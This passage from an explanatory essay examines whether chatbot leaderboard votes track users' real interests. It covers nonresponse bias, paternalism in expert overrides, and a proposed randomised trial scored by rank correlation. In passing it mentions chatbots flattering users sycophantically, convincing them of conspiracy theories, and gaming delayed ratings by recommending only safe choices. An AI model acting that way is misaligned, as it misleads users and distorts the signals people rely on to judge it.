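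Many volunteers would never complete the follow-up. If only 5% of Gemini 4 Carbon's voters did, its margin of error would grow from 10 points to about 45, which is more than the gap between first and fifteenth place.

Missing replies could also reverse a ranking. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot called Beech and another 1,000 use one called Linden. After a month, 60% of Beech's users are satisfied with its advice, compared with 70% of Linden's. Beech's satisfied users reply 40% of the time and its dissatisfied users 20%, perhaps because the dissatisfied ones have stopped visiting the site. Linden's users all reply 30% of the time. Among those who reply, 75% of Beech's users are satisfied and 70% of Linden's, so Beech ranks first even though it satisfied fewer people. Paying everyone to reply would help, as would focusing on a small sample and contacting its members repeatedly.

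Delaying the ratings doesn't help when users never discover a mistake, such as when a chatbot has convinced them of a conspiracy theory. A chatbot could also earn good delayed ratings by recommending only safe choices, since people rarely regret missing opportunities they didn't know about.

### Who may overrule a user?

Every alternative lets someone overrule the person who asked the question. Surge's experts can reject an answer she liked, ImpactBench's contributors can decide she should have done more of the thinking herself, and a citizen panel can impose the majority's values. Even a delayed vote lets her later opinion count against her earlier one. Critics may reasonably call this paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good.

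The objection is weaker when the check concerns a fact. The woman wanted correct advice, so an expert who finds an arithmetic mistake in B is helping her get what she asked for. The objection doesn't apply when the check protects someone else. Mill, who opposed paternalism, accepted that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others, and stopping a chatbot from writing scams fits that principle.

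Checks on what users should want are harder to defend. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, most people who chose the sycophantic chatbot wanted something other than useful advice. An expert who ranks that chatbot last is judging what these users should want, as well as correcting any factual error. They may know what they are giving up and still prefer that chatbot.

A common reply is that people may endorse a restriction after thinking about it, as when a smoker asks a friend to hide their cigarettes. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein similarly argue for influencing choices in ways that leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In the deliberative polls, people who had studied the subject wanted agents to ask clarifying questions. If the woman agrees with them, a leaderboard that credits answer A for its question applies her own standard, even though she didn't follow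 it when she voted.

Some evidence suggests that people can accept criteria that don't match their first choice. In an OpenAI-funded trial in 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans what values should guide a chatbot's advice on divisive subjects such as abortion. About 89% thought the final result was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest.

The economist Robert Sugden has questioned the assumption behind this reply, that people have a rational inner self whose preferences are their real ones. Someone may endorse a strict chatbot on Sunday and want a comforting one on Monday, and it isn't obvious that Sunday's opinion should count for more. Users also have to actually endorse the criteria, because a company can easily claim that they would agree if they thought harder, and that claim is almost impossible for a user to disprove.

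A leaderboard's operators could test the claim by showing people both rankings, explaining how each works, and asking which they want to use. They should also keep publishing the approval ranking, so that people who want a pleasant chatbot can find one. But developers train their chatbots to do well on influential rankings, and if they all followed the experts' list, the chatbot that some users preferred might still disappear.

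### Twenty chatbots and one month

A one-month version of the ideal year-long trial could test whether any of these designs tracks interests better than votes do. Researchers would choose 20 chatbots from the whole of Arena's leaderboard, because the leading ones are too close together. They would recruit 10,400 people who wanted help with a real problem, such as a debt, an exam or a quarrel, and divide them at random:

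- 2,000 would vote in 20 anonymous battles each, using questions about their own problems. Every chatbot would appear in about 4,000 battles, giving a margin of error of roughly 10 Arena points.
- 8,000 would each use one unnamed chatbot for a month, with 400 people per chatbot.
- 400 would get no chatbot, to provide the baseline that Arena's ranking lacks.

Voters and users would be different people, because someone who had read forty answers about their debt would no longer depend on the chatbot they were given. Before the study, the researchers would decide how to combine the outcomes into one score. They could use bank records or exam results where these existed, a well-being questionnaire, and reports from a friend or another person affected. They would follow up with everyone, including people who stopped using their chatbot.

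This is feasible but would be expensive. Arena already assigns models at random in its agent sessions, which numbered 128,244 in one week. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI have run a randomised trial of chatbot use and well-being, but it involved only ChatGPT, so it couldn't test a ranking of different chatbots.

At the end of the month, the researchers would rank the chatbots twice, by votes and by their users' outcomes. If *d* is the difference between a chatbot's places on the two lists, and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

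ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

With 20 chatbots, the bottom of the fraction is 7,980. If the squared differences add up to 266, the correlation is 1 − 1,596/7,980, or 0.8. The table shows how to read three possible results. The typical difference is the square root of the average squared difference. The percentages assume that scores on both measures roughly follow a bell curve.

| Rank correlation | Typical difference in place | Chance that the better-liked of two chatbots also has better outcomes | Approximate 95% range |
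|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 places | 80% | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 7 places | 57% | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 10 places | 33% | −0.8 to −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.8 would be good evidence that votes help people choose a more beneficial chatbot. It wouldn't show that the order of the top three was meaningful, because the agreement might come mainly from very weak chatbots ranking low on both lists. The researchers should repeat the calculation for the ten most popular chatbots, though the smaller sample would make the result less certain. They should also check whether votes predict outcomes better than ordinary tests of ability. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that many AI safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, and votes might too.

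A correlation of 0.2 would mean that choosing the better-liked chatbot was only slightly better than tossing a coin. But it could also result from measuring outcomes badly. Suppose the chatbots' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, measured against the ordinary variation between people. With 400 users per chatbot, random error would be just as large, and even a perfect ranking would be expected to correlate only about 0.7 with the measured outcomes. To check for this, the researchers could split each chatbot's users into two random halves and rank the chatbots separately in each. If the two rankings hardly matched, a low correlation with votes would be weak evidence against the votes.

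A clearly negative correlation would be a reason to stop using votes to choose chatbots for the purposes studied, and to stop training chatbots on votes. The urgency would depend on how far apart first and last place were, which ranks don't show. Whatever the correlation, only a comparison with the group without a chatbot could show whether the 20 chatbots were doing people any good.

More users would make each chatbot's outcome more certain, but the range in the table would remain wide because the study compared only 20 chatbots. With so few, it couldn't reliably tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.7. It could find larger differences between the designs, since the researchers could test them all on the same 20 chatbots. They could have experts rate the chatbots, run the chatbots through ImpactBench, and ask the 8,000 users for a delayed rating before telling them their results. If immediate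 votes had a correlation of 0.2 with the outcomes and delayed ratings had one of 0.8, Arena would have good reason to start sending the follow-up emails.
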